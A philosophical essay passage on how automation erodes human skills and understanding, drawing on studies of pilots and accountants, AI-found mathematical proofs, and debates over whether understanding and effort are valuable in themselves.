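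When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. But five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed them until an alarm warned that the plane was about to stall. Half of the 16 set off that alarm at least four times, although all but one eventually identified the problem. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, in which case the pilots may have been unable to apply it to new ones.

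About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall alarm more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they habitually follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't.

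That may be right, but the researchers measured mind-wandering only during the simulator session. A pilot who was tired that day might have daydreamed more and made more mistakes, whatever his usual habits. No one had tested these pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much better they used to be. But they all said they had learned to navigate the old way during their original training, so some loss is likely.

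In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they could fly well by instruments, then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots could still control the plane, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the plane's position and recognising abnormal situations. This shows that the mental skills of flying fade sooner than the physical ones when people stop flying completely. Airline pilots still fly, however, and could keep thinking about the route while the computer follows it.

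### The accountants and the missing calculation

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of fading understanding, from a Finnish company that stopped using an accounting program. Equipment loses value as it ages, and companies record this loss as depreciation. Companies in Finland can record depreciation in their accounts and leave it out of their tax returns until later, so somebody has to track the difference. For about ten years the program did this automatically and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants.

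News reports make the evidence sound stronger than it is. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) says that a group of accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but the study's evidence of forgetting comes mainly from one person. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. One of the three was the manager, another had lost skills she used to have, and the third had never learned to do the work without the software.

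During the switch to the new system, the accountants couldn't say everything it needed to do, because they didn't know everything the old one did. The people setting it up left out what they called a "luxury feature". One accountant said it took a year to discover that this feature had been allocating differences in depreciation, and that nobody had done so since the switch. By then the figures in the balance sheet no longer matched. An accountant who understood how the company's accounts and tax reports depended on each other could have foreseen that leaving it out would cause trouble.

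The old software came with a guide that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely used it. One of them said you could trust the software "even though you would not always understand everything". This supports Hila's argument that a reliable source removes people's incentive to understand things for themselves. It also suggests that making a system more transparent doesn't help much if its users see no reason to learn how it works.

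*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper about the accounting firm, describes how such a loss can build up. People who rely on a system become complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, make less effort to keep up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully. As their skills fade, they need the system more. They and their managers may not notice the loss while the system continues to work. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

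This explanation is plausible, but it rests on what people at one company remembered, and nobody tested what the accountants knew before, during or after their years with the software. Professional accountants reviewed the researchers' model, but they could judge only whether it matched their experience, not whether the software had caused the loss. Research on other office systems has produced mixed results. The 2018 paper cites studies suggesting that auditors who use decision aids for a long time come to know less, but it also cites a study by Sayed that found no deskilling among people using company-wide planning software. Another study it cites, by Orellana, suggests that people may come to know less about a task but more about the system that does it.

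The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, working out the old software's methods from the forms it had produced, and comparing their own calculations with its records. They also took courses and wrote manuals for each other. The change frustrated their manager, who nevertheless thought the staff had become better at telling whether a figure made sense. For the hardest cases, the accountants paid the company that had made the old software for help, because people there still knew how to do the work.

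## Why understanding might matter when the answer is already right

The Finnish accountants noticed what they no longer understood only because their company replaced its software. If the company had kept the old program, which worked, the balance sheet would have continued to balance and nobody would have needed to know how to allocate depreciation. According to premise 5, the accountants would still have lacked something valuable. Understanding might be valuable because it is useful (instrumental value), or it might be worth having even if nobody ever uses it (final value).

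### If the predictions keep getting better

People who understand a subject can catch errors, cope with new situations, choose what to do about a problem and explain their decisions to the people affected. Better prediction systems reduce the usefulness of some of these abilities more than others.

Accurate prediction most clearly reduces the need for people to catch errors. A doctor who understands breast cancer may notice a risk score that makes no sense, but the fewer mistakes the program makes, the less often this will help. When she disagrees with a very accurate program, she is also more likely to be the one who is wrong. If the program never made a mistake, she wouldn't need her understanding to check its scores.

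A program's good record may not carry over to new situations, because developers usually test it on cases like those it has already handled. For example, a new arthritis drug might make breast tissue look different on a mammogram without affecting the risk of cancer. A program with an excellent record might then give every woman who takes the drug too high a score. Doctors who knew what the drug does to breast tissue could foresee this, but without that knowledge they might need years of results to discover the problem. Understanding would lose this use only if programs also became reliable in untested conditions.

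A more accurate prediction may not help with choosing what to do. A doctor who knew for certain that a patient would get cancer without treatment still wouldn't know which treatment would prevent it. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011) cites the philosopher James Woodward's point that people who grasp how things depend on one another can control the world as well as predict it. A program that correctly predicted the result of every treatment could do much of the work of choosing one.

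The patient would still have to decide which result she wanted. One treatment might give her slightly better odds of survival, and another might leave her with more energy. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* points out that understanding their alternatives may change people's goals, as well as help them pursue the goals they already had. A program, like the earring in the fable, could also predict which treatment she would be happiest with, but she would still have to decide whether to choose on that basis.

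| Use of understanding | Does it matter less as predictions get more accurate? | What else could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Yes | A second system that checks the first |
| Coping with new situations | Only if the accuracy extends to them | A system that stays reliable when conditions change |
| Choosing what to do | Not if the system only forecasts what will happen anyway | A system that predicts the result of each possible action |
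| Giving reasons | No | A system that states its real reasons in a form people can use |

A good enough system could therefore do most of these jobs, but it would need to do much more than predict accurately. Giving reasons is the hardest to hand over, because some people think a correct decision can still wrong someone who never learns the reason for it.

### Decisions that seem to need reasons

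Suppose a bank's program correctly predicts that a woman would fail to repay a loan, and the bank turns her down. She asks why, and the bank tells her only that the program is almost always right. That is a good reason to believe the prediction, but she still doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card or look for a steadier job before applying again.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to look after their own interests. Knowing the rules in advance lets people plan around them, and knowing how the institution applied them lets people challenge mistakes. As a program improves, people have less need to challenge mistakes but just as much need to plan, since the woman would have to guess what to change even if the program were perfect.

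Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. There are other ways to protect borrowers, such as having independent auditors check the program for unfairness or letting people appeal to a human. If the only explainable programs were less accurate, a bank that insisted on explanations would turn away some people who would have repaid.

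These alternatives protect people against mistakes better than they help people plan. To plan, however, the woman only needs to know which changes would get her the loan, not how the program works, and the bank could list those changes in a letter that its own staff didn't understand. So even if Vredenburgh is right, her argument supports giving people a modest understanding of their own case, and it gives the loan officer little reason to understand lending.

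Moral judgement seems to demand more than a correct answer. We don't think less of a traveller for trusting a railway timetable, but Hills argued in 2009 that people have strong reasons not to settle moral questions just by taking someone's word, even a trustworthy person's. She thinks acting well includes doing the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who avoids meat only because an authority says to may be doing the right thing, but isn't responding to the animals' suffering, however reliable the authority is.

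Sliwa (2012) defended people who rely on moral advice. A man arguing with his sister about an inheritance may know he can't be impartial, so he asks a fair-minded friend what he owes her and does what the friend says. He seems to be acting well, because he cares more about treating his sister fairly than about trusting his own judgement.

Sliwa's argument is convincing about the inheritance, but less so about a man who always asks his friend what to do and never learns what makes an action unfair. He might treat everyone correctly, but he could hardly apologise to his sister in his own words, because he wouldn't know why his behaviour had been wrong. If moral understanding matters in this way, it is an exception to the pattern in the table, because better advice can't make up for its absence.

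### Two proofs that nobody needs to check

Mathematics provides a cleaner test. In November 2026, researchers announced that AI had found proofs of two famous conjectures, and computers have checked every step of both. The proofs have no errors left to catch, and no patient needs treatment or borrower an explanation, so whatever mathematicians still lack must be something other than correctness.

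The first conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is the claim, made in 1859, that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one straight line. Their positions determine how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's own checker and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines later passed too.

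Mathematicians do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. Results from number theory set an upper limit on a certain sum involving prime numbers.
2. If any of the zeros lay to the right of the line, the sum would break that limit, so none do.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line. A zero on the left would therefore have a mirror image on the right, where there are none, so all of them must be on the line.

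Almost anyone can follow the third part, and experts know the methods of the second well. It is hard to see why the limit in the first part holds. With the help of AI, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof, which reduces the first part to thirteen statements but does not fully prove any of them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge had not mastered much of the mathematics around the proof when he released it.

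The proof is opaque in a different way from a program that gives only a risk score. Anyone can look up any line and see which earlier lines it depends on, but there are too many lines for a person to take in, and following each one separately wouldn't reveal which ideas make the whole argument work.

The second conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009, comes from research on quantum computers, which can solve some problems far faster than ordinary ones. It concerns formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is between 0 and 1. If such a formula multiplies together at most *d* of its inputs at a time, and its output varies a good deal when the inputs are random, the conjecture says that at least one input must have a substantial influence on the output. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof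 shows this influence is at least roughly 1/*d*⁶, however many inputs there are.

Aaronson and Ambainis had already worked out what this would imply for quantum computers. When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about some data, a formula of this kind gives the chance that it answers yes. If the computer reads the data *T* times, *d* is at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can therefore find an influential input, read it, and repeat this until the formula's output hardly varies. It can then roughly predict the quantum computer's answer. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

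PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the start-up Physical Superintelligence had found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. Other experts have since gone through and understood it, and four researchers have written an exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

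But he did understand what followed from it. Another computer scientist told his many followers that the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, the hope that quantum computers can do things ordinary ones can't. Aaronson explained that the theorem is about random data, while the famous quantum method for factoring large numbers depends on a repeating pattern. To avoid this mistake, people need to understand what the theorem says, not just that it is true, but they don't need to understand how the proof works.

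### What mathematicians want from a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a correct answer is not enough to solve a mathematical problem. Their paper *After Math* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they know and use to make further progress. In the past, proofs were usually both, because nobody could write a long logical proof without some of the key ideas. By this standard, the second conjecture now has both kinds of proof and the Riemann hypothesis has only the logical kind.

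In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and treat intelligibility and insight as part of what makes something a proof. This seems too strong. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results are now secure whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

An argument that people can read also has limits. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. It became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it. Torres also mentions a paper by Bastounis and two colleagues about OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released both a Lean proof and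 a written one, and the paper shows that the two don't correspond, so a mathematician who studied the written version would be learning an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

Mathematicians still want understanding in large part because it is useful for further work. In September 2026, before anyone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) observed that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. He worried that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. On this view, people wanted the problem solved largely for what they would learn by working on it.

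In Alpöge's own work, understanding one result helped produce another. He recognised a familiar method in one of the arguments that OpenAI had released in October, and he steered Claude towards a setting where a similar approach might work. But he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so it is unclear how long people's understanding will remain useful in this way.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He calls this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless one is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. If AI could do that better than people, the main instrumental reason for people to understand the proofs would disappear. Anyone who still thought people should understand them would have to say that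 understanding has final value.

### Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

Grimm describes several attempts to explain what is special about understanding. Zagzebski's is that people can tell from the inside whether they understand something, which they often can't do with knowledge. But people have felt just as sure about connections that don't exist, such as the one between star signs and fortunes. Grimm replies that a believer in astrology does grasp a model of how the stars are supposed to affect people. He calls this subjective understanding, and says that objective understanding also requires the model to be accurate. Only subjective understanding, which the believer in astrology also has, could be obvious from the inside.

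Kvanvig suggests that understanding is valuable because it satisfies people's curiosity and brings an inquiry to a proper close. Grimm objects that people may instead want to make sense of the world because doing so is good. He also thinks people want to make sense of it correctly, so an astrologer who feels satisfied and stops asking questions has not found what he was looking for.

Wayne Riggs links understanding to wisdom, and Pritchard argues that understanding is valuable because it is an achievement, so its value depends on the value of achievement in general.

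Grimm himself suggests that someone who understands has a mind that mirrors the world more deeply. A student who accepts on a teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief, but one who can also see how a change in one quantity affects the others has taken in something of how the world works. *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm 2015) describes a related complaint about knowledge, that if knowing something takes only a reliable connection to the facts, knowledge may be good only in the way an accurate thermometer is good.

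This is the most promising of these accounts for the argument about prediction, because it doesn't depend on how people feel or how hard they have worked. It also fits the Riemann proof. Mathematicians now know where the zeros are, but their minds don't yet reflect the connections that determine the zeros' positions. But the account is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that a deeper reflection of the world is worth having for its own sake. Grimm himself says there is more reason to doubt that people value understanding this way than that they value it for practical reasons.

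Some understanding also seems to have little value, such as understanding why a feather fell to the left. Grimm doubts that this is worth more than knowing some profound fact. Carter and Gordon respond to problems like this by limiting the special value to the understanding of whole subjects. Grimm considers a more modest claim, that understanding something is better than merely knowing the same thing. Understanding why the feather fell to the left would then be better than learning from someone else that a draught caused it, though the difference might be tiny.

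Even if understanding is valuable for its own sake, that value gives people little reason to understand every prediction they use. An office worker who accepts a program's forecast of next week's paper use without understanding it loses hardly anything. But a biologist who stopped trying to understand how cells work would lose a great deal, even if a program could answer all her questions.

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), J. D. Trout and the philosopher Michael Bishop argue that people should judge a way of reasoning largely by how reliably it answers important questions. Simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do, yet experts override them because they feel they understand the case. Trout had already argued that this feeling is a poor guide to the truth. If so, someone who rejects a more accurate formula to keep the feeling gives up accuracy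 for what may be only an illusion of understanding.

This is a strong objection to trusting one's own sense of understanding, and to preferring a doctor's explanation to a program that would save more lives. It is weaker when accuracy isn't at stake. Mathematicians who study the Riemann proof don't give up any accuracy by doing so. Someone can also agree that accuracy should usually take priority and still think that losing understanding is bad.

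Perhaps the best test is to imagine that AI will do all future mathematics, and that it offers to spend an evening helping you understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. You could never use what you learned, and nobody would know you had learned it. Many people would accept, and not only for pleasure, since they would feel cheated if the explanation turned out to be false. This suggests that they value understanding itself, although it doesn't prove they are right to. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a Cambridge talk about the proof drew almost more people than the lecture theatre could hold, but some of them may have hoped to use the ideas in their own work.

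### Who needs to understand?

Even if understanding is valuable, that doesn't settle who should understand a prediction. It could be every user, enough members of a profession, or at least one person. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three recent AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, and puts the Riemann proof last. He is judging mathematicians as a group, and no one expects each of them to work through every proof. Aaronson, for example, can use the theorem about his own conjecture and leave the proof to others.

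For many purposes, only some people in a profession need to understand, as long as others can find them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* says that a group has collective understanding when its members understand different things and can locate and combine each other's expertise, examine their disagreements, and keep doing so as people leave and new evidence arrives. Neither a file containing the right answer nor a group whose last expert is about to retire meets this standard.

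Understanding may help little if the only people who have it work somewhere else. The firm that made the Finnish accountants' old software could have told them about the missing calculation, but for a year nobody in their office understood enough to ask. A hospital might have the same problem if only the makers of a risk program understood it. They could explain a strange result once a doctor reported it, but the doctor would first have to realise that it was strange.

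Some of the other reasons for understanding require particular people to understand. A borrower needs to know what would change the bank's decision about her, and she gains nothing if only an engineer knows. If Hills is right about morality, each person needs to see for themselves why an action is wrong. And if understanding has final value because of how a mind mirrors the world, each person who understands the Riemann proof adds something valuable, even if thousands of others already understand it.

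Even if Claude already understands the proof, its understanding wouldn't give Buzzard what he says mathematicians lack, just as the fire chief's understanding of faulty wiring didn't explain the fire to the boy. Claude's understanding might be enough if all anyone wanted was the next theorem.

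## Whether effort is valuable in itself

Suppose Ruth and Peter, two retired mathematicians, both want to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Ruth has an AI explain the proof to her over a few weeks. Peter refuses all help, struggles with the problem for ten years, and ends up understanding it exactly as well as she does. If effort is valuable in itself, Peter's ten years contained something good that Ruth missed. If effort is valuable only as a means, he just took much longer to reach the same understanding, though he may have enjoyed the work.

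### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford offers the most developed defence of Peter's side in her book *Achievement* (2015). In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) explains that an achievement has a process and a product, such as writing a novel and the finished novel. The process must be difficult, and the person must bring about the product competently. Winning the lottery is not an achievement. Tying shoelaces is not one for most people, but it is for a man with one arm.

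Bradford thinks a task is difficult because of the effort it takes. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that Bradford separates difficulty from complexity. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes is simple but difficult. She also counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, a task that took a tiny effort for long enough would be more difficult than an hour of extremely hard work.

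The value of an achievement can't always come from its product, because some products are worth nothing. Just being at the top of Mount Everest has little value, and a helicopter can take people to a summit. Bradford thinks that because the climb is difficult, the climber achieves something the passenger doesn't. When Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter, he was complaining that their users miss out on learning, but Bradford's point would hold even if the climber learned nothing.

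Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty is good. Perfectionism is the theory that people's lives go well when they develop and use characteristically human capacities. Most perfectionists include reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will, which people use whenever they make an effort. Doing something difficult competently uses both, and according to von Kriegstein, Bradford thinks combining them in a single activity adds further value.

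Even Bradford, the leading defender of effort, doesn't think that trying hard is enough. Her theory also requires competence, which depends on understanding. People bring about a result competently when they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions cause it. Someone who spends weeks rewording questions to a chatbot until it produces a working program may try very hard, but if she has no idea why the last version worked, she has achieved less than you might expect from her effort.

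### When a gifted person finds it easy

If difficulty makes achievements valuable, a brilliant mathematician who finds a proof easy seems to achieve less than a mediocre one who struggles with it. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, accepts something like this. He distinguishes the amount of mental or physical energy a person uses from the share of their available energy they use. He compares two political donors, one who gives $31 million, which is 1 per cent of his wealth, and one who gives $2,500, which is half of his. The second makes the greater sacrifice. Von Kriegstein thinks the share of energy matters more when we judge what someone has achieved, so swimming 1,000 metres is a greater achievement for a nine-year-old than for Michael Phelps.

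Von Kriegstein also imagines proving a simple theorem that the mathematician John Nash could prove too. If von Kriegstein needs many false starts and Nash doesn't, von Kriegstein's proof is the greater achievement. But if he happens to think of the right idea at once and works no harder than Nash, their achievements are equal, although he will probably be more pleased with himself than Nash will. When people admire students who get top marks without trying, von Kriegstein argues, they are admiring the students' ability rather than their achievement.

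Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, finds this kind of answer unconvincing. She describes a violinist who practises a complex piece for months and then plays it perfectly and without strain. He can reasonably be proud of the ease as well as the accuracy, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford could say that the real achievement was the years of practice. Hirji answers that if the violinist injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less, though he had practised just as much.

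Hirji seems right about this. If the value of a performance depended mainly on the effort it took, every hour of practice that made the piece easier would make the concert less valuable. The same would be true of a radiologist's work once she could find a tumour in seconds rather than ten minutes. It would be odd to think her work was less of an achievement because she had become better at it.

Effort can also come from obstacles unrelated to the activity. Hirji adapts Virginia Woolf's story of Judith, a fictional sister of Shakespeare's. Judith has as much talent as her brother William, but her family keeps her busy with housework and discourages her from writing, so she produces only mediocre sonnets. She may have to try harder than he does to write anything at all. Bradford can say that this makes her determination more impressive, and that William's plays are better for reasons unrelated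 to their value as achievements. But the obstacles also keep Judith from becoming the poet she could have been, and that loss is hard to explain on a theory that counts them as a source of value.

Hirji therefore proposes that an achievement is something a person does competently that tests the limits of one of their capacities. She suggests that these capacities include theoretical and practical reason, creativity, physical ability and perhaps the will. On this view, Judith achieves a lot as a determined person and little as a poet. This better explains what a doctor might miss by accepting a program's answers. A doctor who struggles with badly designed software all day uses her will, yet nobody thinks that better software would deprive her of anything. But if a program does all her diagnosing, she no longer uses her reason anywhere near fully, and that could be a loss even if she found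 diagnosis easy.

### Is understanding an achievement?

Pritchard thinks understanding is an achievement with final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, even when it takes little effort. Carter and Gordon set out his argument in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. A cognitive achievement is a success, such as reaching the truth, that comes about because of the person's own ability. Pritchard thinks some of these successes are too easy or passive to have final value, so he reserves it for *strong* achievements, in which a person either overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability. He thinks understanding why something is so always meets this standard, because people have to piece the explanation together, and anyone who does so easily must be skilled.

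Carter and Gordon reply that some explanations are easy for everybody, as in their example of an unplugged tumble-dryer. They also imagine Forrest, a fire officer with a few weeks' experience who isn't especially bright. He notices faulty wiring in a burnt-out house and remembers from the first days of his training that faulty wiring causes fires. He understands why the house burned down, although an expert who had analysed the flames would understand it far better. If Pritchard denied that Forrest understands the fire, he would also have to deny that people understand many of the ordinary things they seem to understand.

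The objection shows that not all understanding is a strong achievement, but much of it may still be one. Even if so, Pritchard's argument would give little reason to value effort for its own sake. An expert who sees the explanation at once meets his standard for a strong achievement through her ability, as Hirji's violinist does. Peter and Ruth could both meet it too, because following an explanation of the Riemann proof would take a great deal of mathematical ability.

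### Choosing the harder way

Washing clothes with a washboard is much harder than using a machine, so on Bradford's theory it can be an achievement. It would be absurd to conclude that people should get rid of their washing machines. Bradford replies that people often choose the harder way. They bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and what people do in their free time is a good guide to what they think is worth doing for its own sake. She doesn't claim that difficulty matters most. Someone who spends all day on laundry has less time for work, friends and children, which are also difficult and usually more worthwhile.

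This explains why few people should wash their clothes by hand, but it still implies that they always have *some* reason to. Hobbies don't clearly support that. A home baker may enjoy kneading dough, like the smell, and want to become good at baking. If difficulty itself attracted her, she would also have a reason to bake with one hand. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) draw on work by Hannah Maslen and others to argue similarly that people don't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. They add that finding an easier way to do a task can be an achievement too.

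The philosopher Douglas Portmore gives an example closer to automated prediction. He could solve a set of very simple arithmetic problems with pencil and paper or buy a calculator. Using pencil and paper takes more effort, but he thinks it makes the task only more tedious, not more difficult. Von Kriegstein proposes that, in such cases, effort adds nothing to an achievement if the person making the effort believes it doesn't improve her chances of success. If she tries several methods because she doesn't know which will work, all that effort counts, except any she spends on a method after deciding that it will fail.

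The rule also applies to a doctor who believes that a program estimates cancer risk more accurately than she does. If her goal is to get the right figure, working it out by hand adds nothing to her achievement. But if her goal is to work out the figure herself, the program can't help her reach it, just as a helicopter can't help anyone climb a mountain. Peter's ten years make sense only if he had a goal like this. Whether his effort adds to his achievement therefore depends on what he was trying to do.

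The discussion so far has mixed the claim that effort is good on its own with the claim that effort can make a worthwhile pursuit better, as salt improves a meal without being worth eating by itself. Suppose a woman spends a year trying to decode a message that turns out to be random letters. She has no product and therefore no achievement, but Bradford's theory still implies that the year had some value because she used her will. Someone who accepts only the second claim can say that her effort came to nothing and that this is why her story is sad.

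The same disagreement arises over art theft. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford thinks a theft can be an achievement and that the thief's effort keeps its value even though the result is bad. She rejects the idea that effort loses its value whenever the result is bad, partly because an elaborate practical joke would then be worth nothing as an achievement. That is a fair point about jokes, but a defender of the weaker claim could answer that jokes are worthwhile in another way, because people enjoy them.

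If effort is good in itself, people lose something whenever a machine saves them demanding mental work, whatever the work was for. A weaker and more plausible claim is that they lose something only when the effort would have been part of something worth doing. *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), by an engineer writing for RAND, makes a similar distinction. He learned to draw plans with a pencil and eraser and thinks computers made that skill obsolete "for the better", but he still wants people to do the hard work of becoming proficient in core skills. His reasons are mostly instrumental, however, because he values those skills as a foundation for innovation.

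### What people feel and choose

Psychologists used to treat effort mainly as a cost that people try to avoid. In 2018 Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola argued that people also value effort, sometimes because it is hard, and called this the effort paradox. One of their examples was the IKEA effect, which Michael Norton and colleagues reported in 2012. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered an average of 78 cents to keep it, while others offered 48 cents for an identical box that came assembled. People who were stopped before they finished offered much less. The participants seem to have valued effort that led to a finished box, which fits the claim that effort is valuable when it produces something better than it fits the claim that effort is valuable in itself.

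The news site EnterpriseAM describes two of the explanations in Inzlicht's research: people feel prouder of things that were harder to do, and they may have learned to enjoy hard work because they expect to feel good afterwards. An experiment that Georgia Clay and colleagues published in 2022 supports the idea that people can learn to like effort. They gave some people bigger rewards for working harder on a task, while other people's rewards didn't depend on effort. Those rewarded for effort later chose harder arithmetic problems than the others did, although they knew they would get no reward for them.

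Other evidence suggests that mental effort usually feels bad. In 2024 Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people from 29 countries rated how hard they worked on tasks and how frustrated or annoyed they felt. The more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it. This was true of every kind of task and group they studied, though the link was weaker in Asian countries. Hard tasks also give people more chances to fail, so failure might cause some of the frustration.

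Bijleveld pointed out that the millions of people who play chess, which takes a lot of mental effort, may play despite the effort because they like other things about the game. This is a problem for Bradford's argument from hobbies, because if home bakers put up with the work for the sake of the bread, their choices aren't evidence that they value difficulty.

People also differ in what they take difficulty to mean. *Trait and State Identity-Based Motivation* (2025) measured how strongly people believe that a task that is hard to think about must be important to them, and how strongly they believe it must be impossible and so not worth the effort. In a study of 216 undergraduates, those who more often took difficulty as a sign of impossibility later preferred easier tasks. In another study, students who took it as a sign of importance reported more meaningful engagement with their studies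 from day to day. Students who take difficulty as a sign of impossibility may be quicker to ask a chatbot for the answer, but these studies didn't test that.

None of these findings can settle whether effort is valuable. The unpleasantness of effort doesn't show that it is worthless. Grief is unpleasant too, but many people think it would be worse to feel nothing when a friend dies. People's liking for effort doesn't show that it is valuable either, since people can learn to like all sorts of things when they are rewarded for them. Two people could accept every result and still disagree about Peter, because one could say that Clay's participants learned to appreciate something good, while the other could say that they picked up a useful habit.

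The findings are useful for checking claims about what people want. The fact that so many people avoid effort challenges the claim that everyone can see its value, and the findings about the storage boxes challenge the claim that people only ever want results.

### When machines take over the achievement

In November 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo three years earlier, retired from professional Go. He said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm use his retirement to introduce "achievement gaps", which appear when automation takes away people's opportunities to achieve things at work. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable its result is, how far the person's own actions, rather than luck, produced that result, how much effort, time or stress it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily.

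Automation can reduce the first three of these even when people keep their jobs. A worker who used to build cars may end up maintaining the robots that build them, which Danaher and Nyholm compare to going from musician to road crew. A warehouse worker who follows a route an algorithm planned no longer uses judgement in choosing it. She may walk more miles than before, but Danaher and Nyholm don't think the extra effort makes up for having less valuable work to do.

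Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that gaps will appear but doubts that people will have fewer achievements overall. He imagines a rural doctor whose program diagnoses cancer as well as an elite specialist. She has lost the achievement of making the diagnosis herself, but diagnosis is only a step towards healing people, and she now heals patients who would previously have died. Scripter calls this achievement spread, because less skilled doctors can now achieve things that once required a specialist. The program may also free her for other difficult tasks, such as choosing treatments, which he calls an achievement swap. He quotes an economist who says statistical software replaced tedious calculations with conceptual work that is just as difficult and more enjoyable.

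Scripter raises an objection to his own argument. A woman who could cure any illness by touching the patient would save countless lives, but she would do so without effort, so it would be hard to call the cures achievements. He replies that real doctors aren't like her, because a program that diagnoses cancer leaves them plenty of other difficult work. That is a good answer as long as such work remains. Each further task that a program takes over makes doctors more like her, and philosophers can't predict whether new tasks will replace the old ones.

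Scripter's argument also does not address the worry about understanding. The rural doctor may achieve more than ever while understanding less about why her patients have cancer. Someone can also understand something without achieving much, as in the easy case of the unplugged dryer.

People could instead look for achievement outside work. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants to play golf. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a utopia where machines provide everything and anyone can look up the answer to any scientific question. One inhabitant, William Seeker, still wants to discover things and asks people not to tell him the answers, like someone doing a crossword. Suits thought Seeker would be playing a game.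 Peter is in the same position, and so is anyone who switches off a chatbot to solve a problem alone.

This reply works well for people who mainly want a challenge. Chess and Go programs have been better than every human player for years, and people still play each other. But Lee Sedol quit playing professionally, apparently because being the best human was no longer what he wanted. Many researchers also want to discover something nobody knows, and a game can't give them that if an AI already knows it. Suits himself ended by imagining people abandoning his utopia because they couldn't bear to feel useless. Danaher and Nyholm also worry that automation may open gaps in hobbies and sports as well as at work.

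### Whose effort, and who pays for it?

An amateur mathematician might spend her evenings on a problem that AI has already solved. The time is her own, so if she thinks the struggle is worthwhile, she doesn't need to show that it produces anything. She can also stop whenever she likes, or read the solution when she gets bored.

A student can have the same reason to solve a problem alone, besides whatever the effort teaches her. Her teacher needs a different justification for making her do it, because most pupils haven't chosen algebra as a hobby. A teacher who bans chatbots to help pupils learn can point to evidence about learning, but one who bans them because struggle is good in itself is asking pupils to accept a controversial theory of value.

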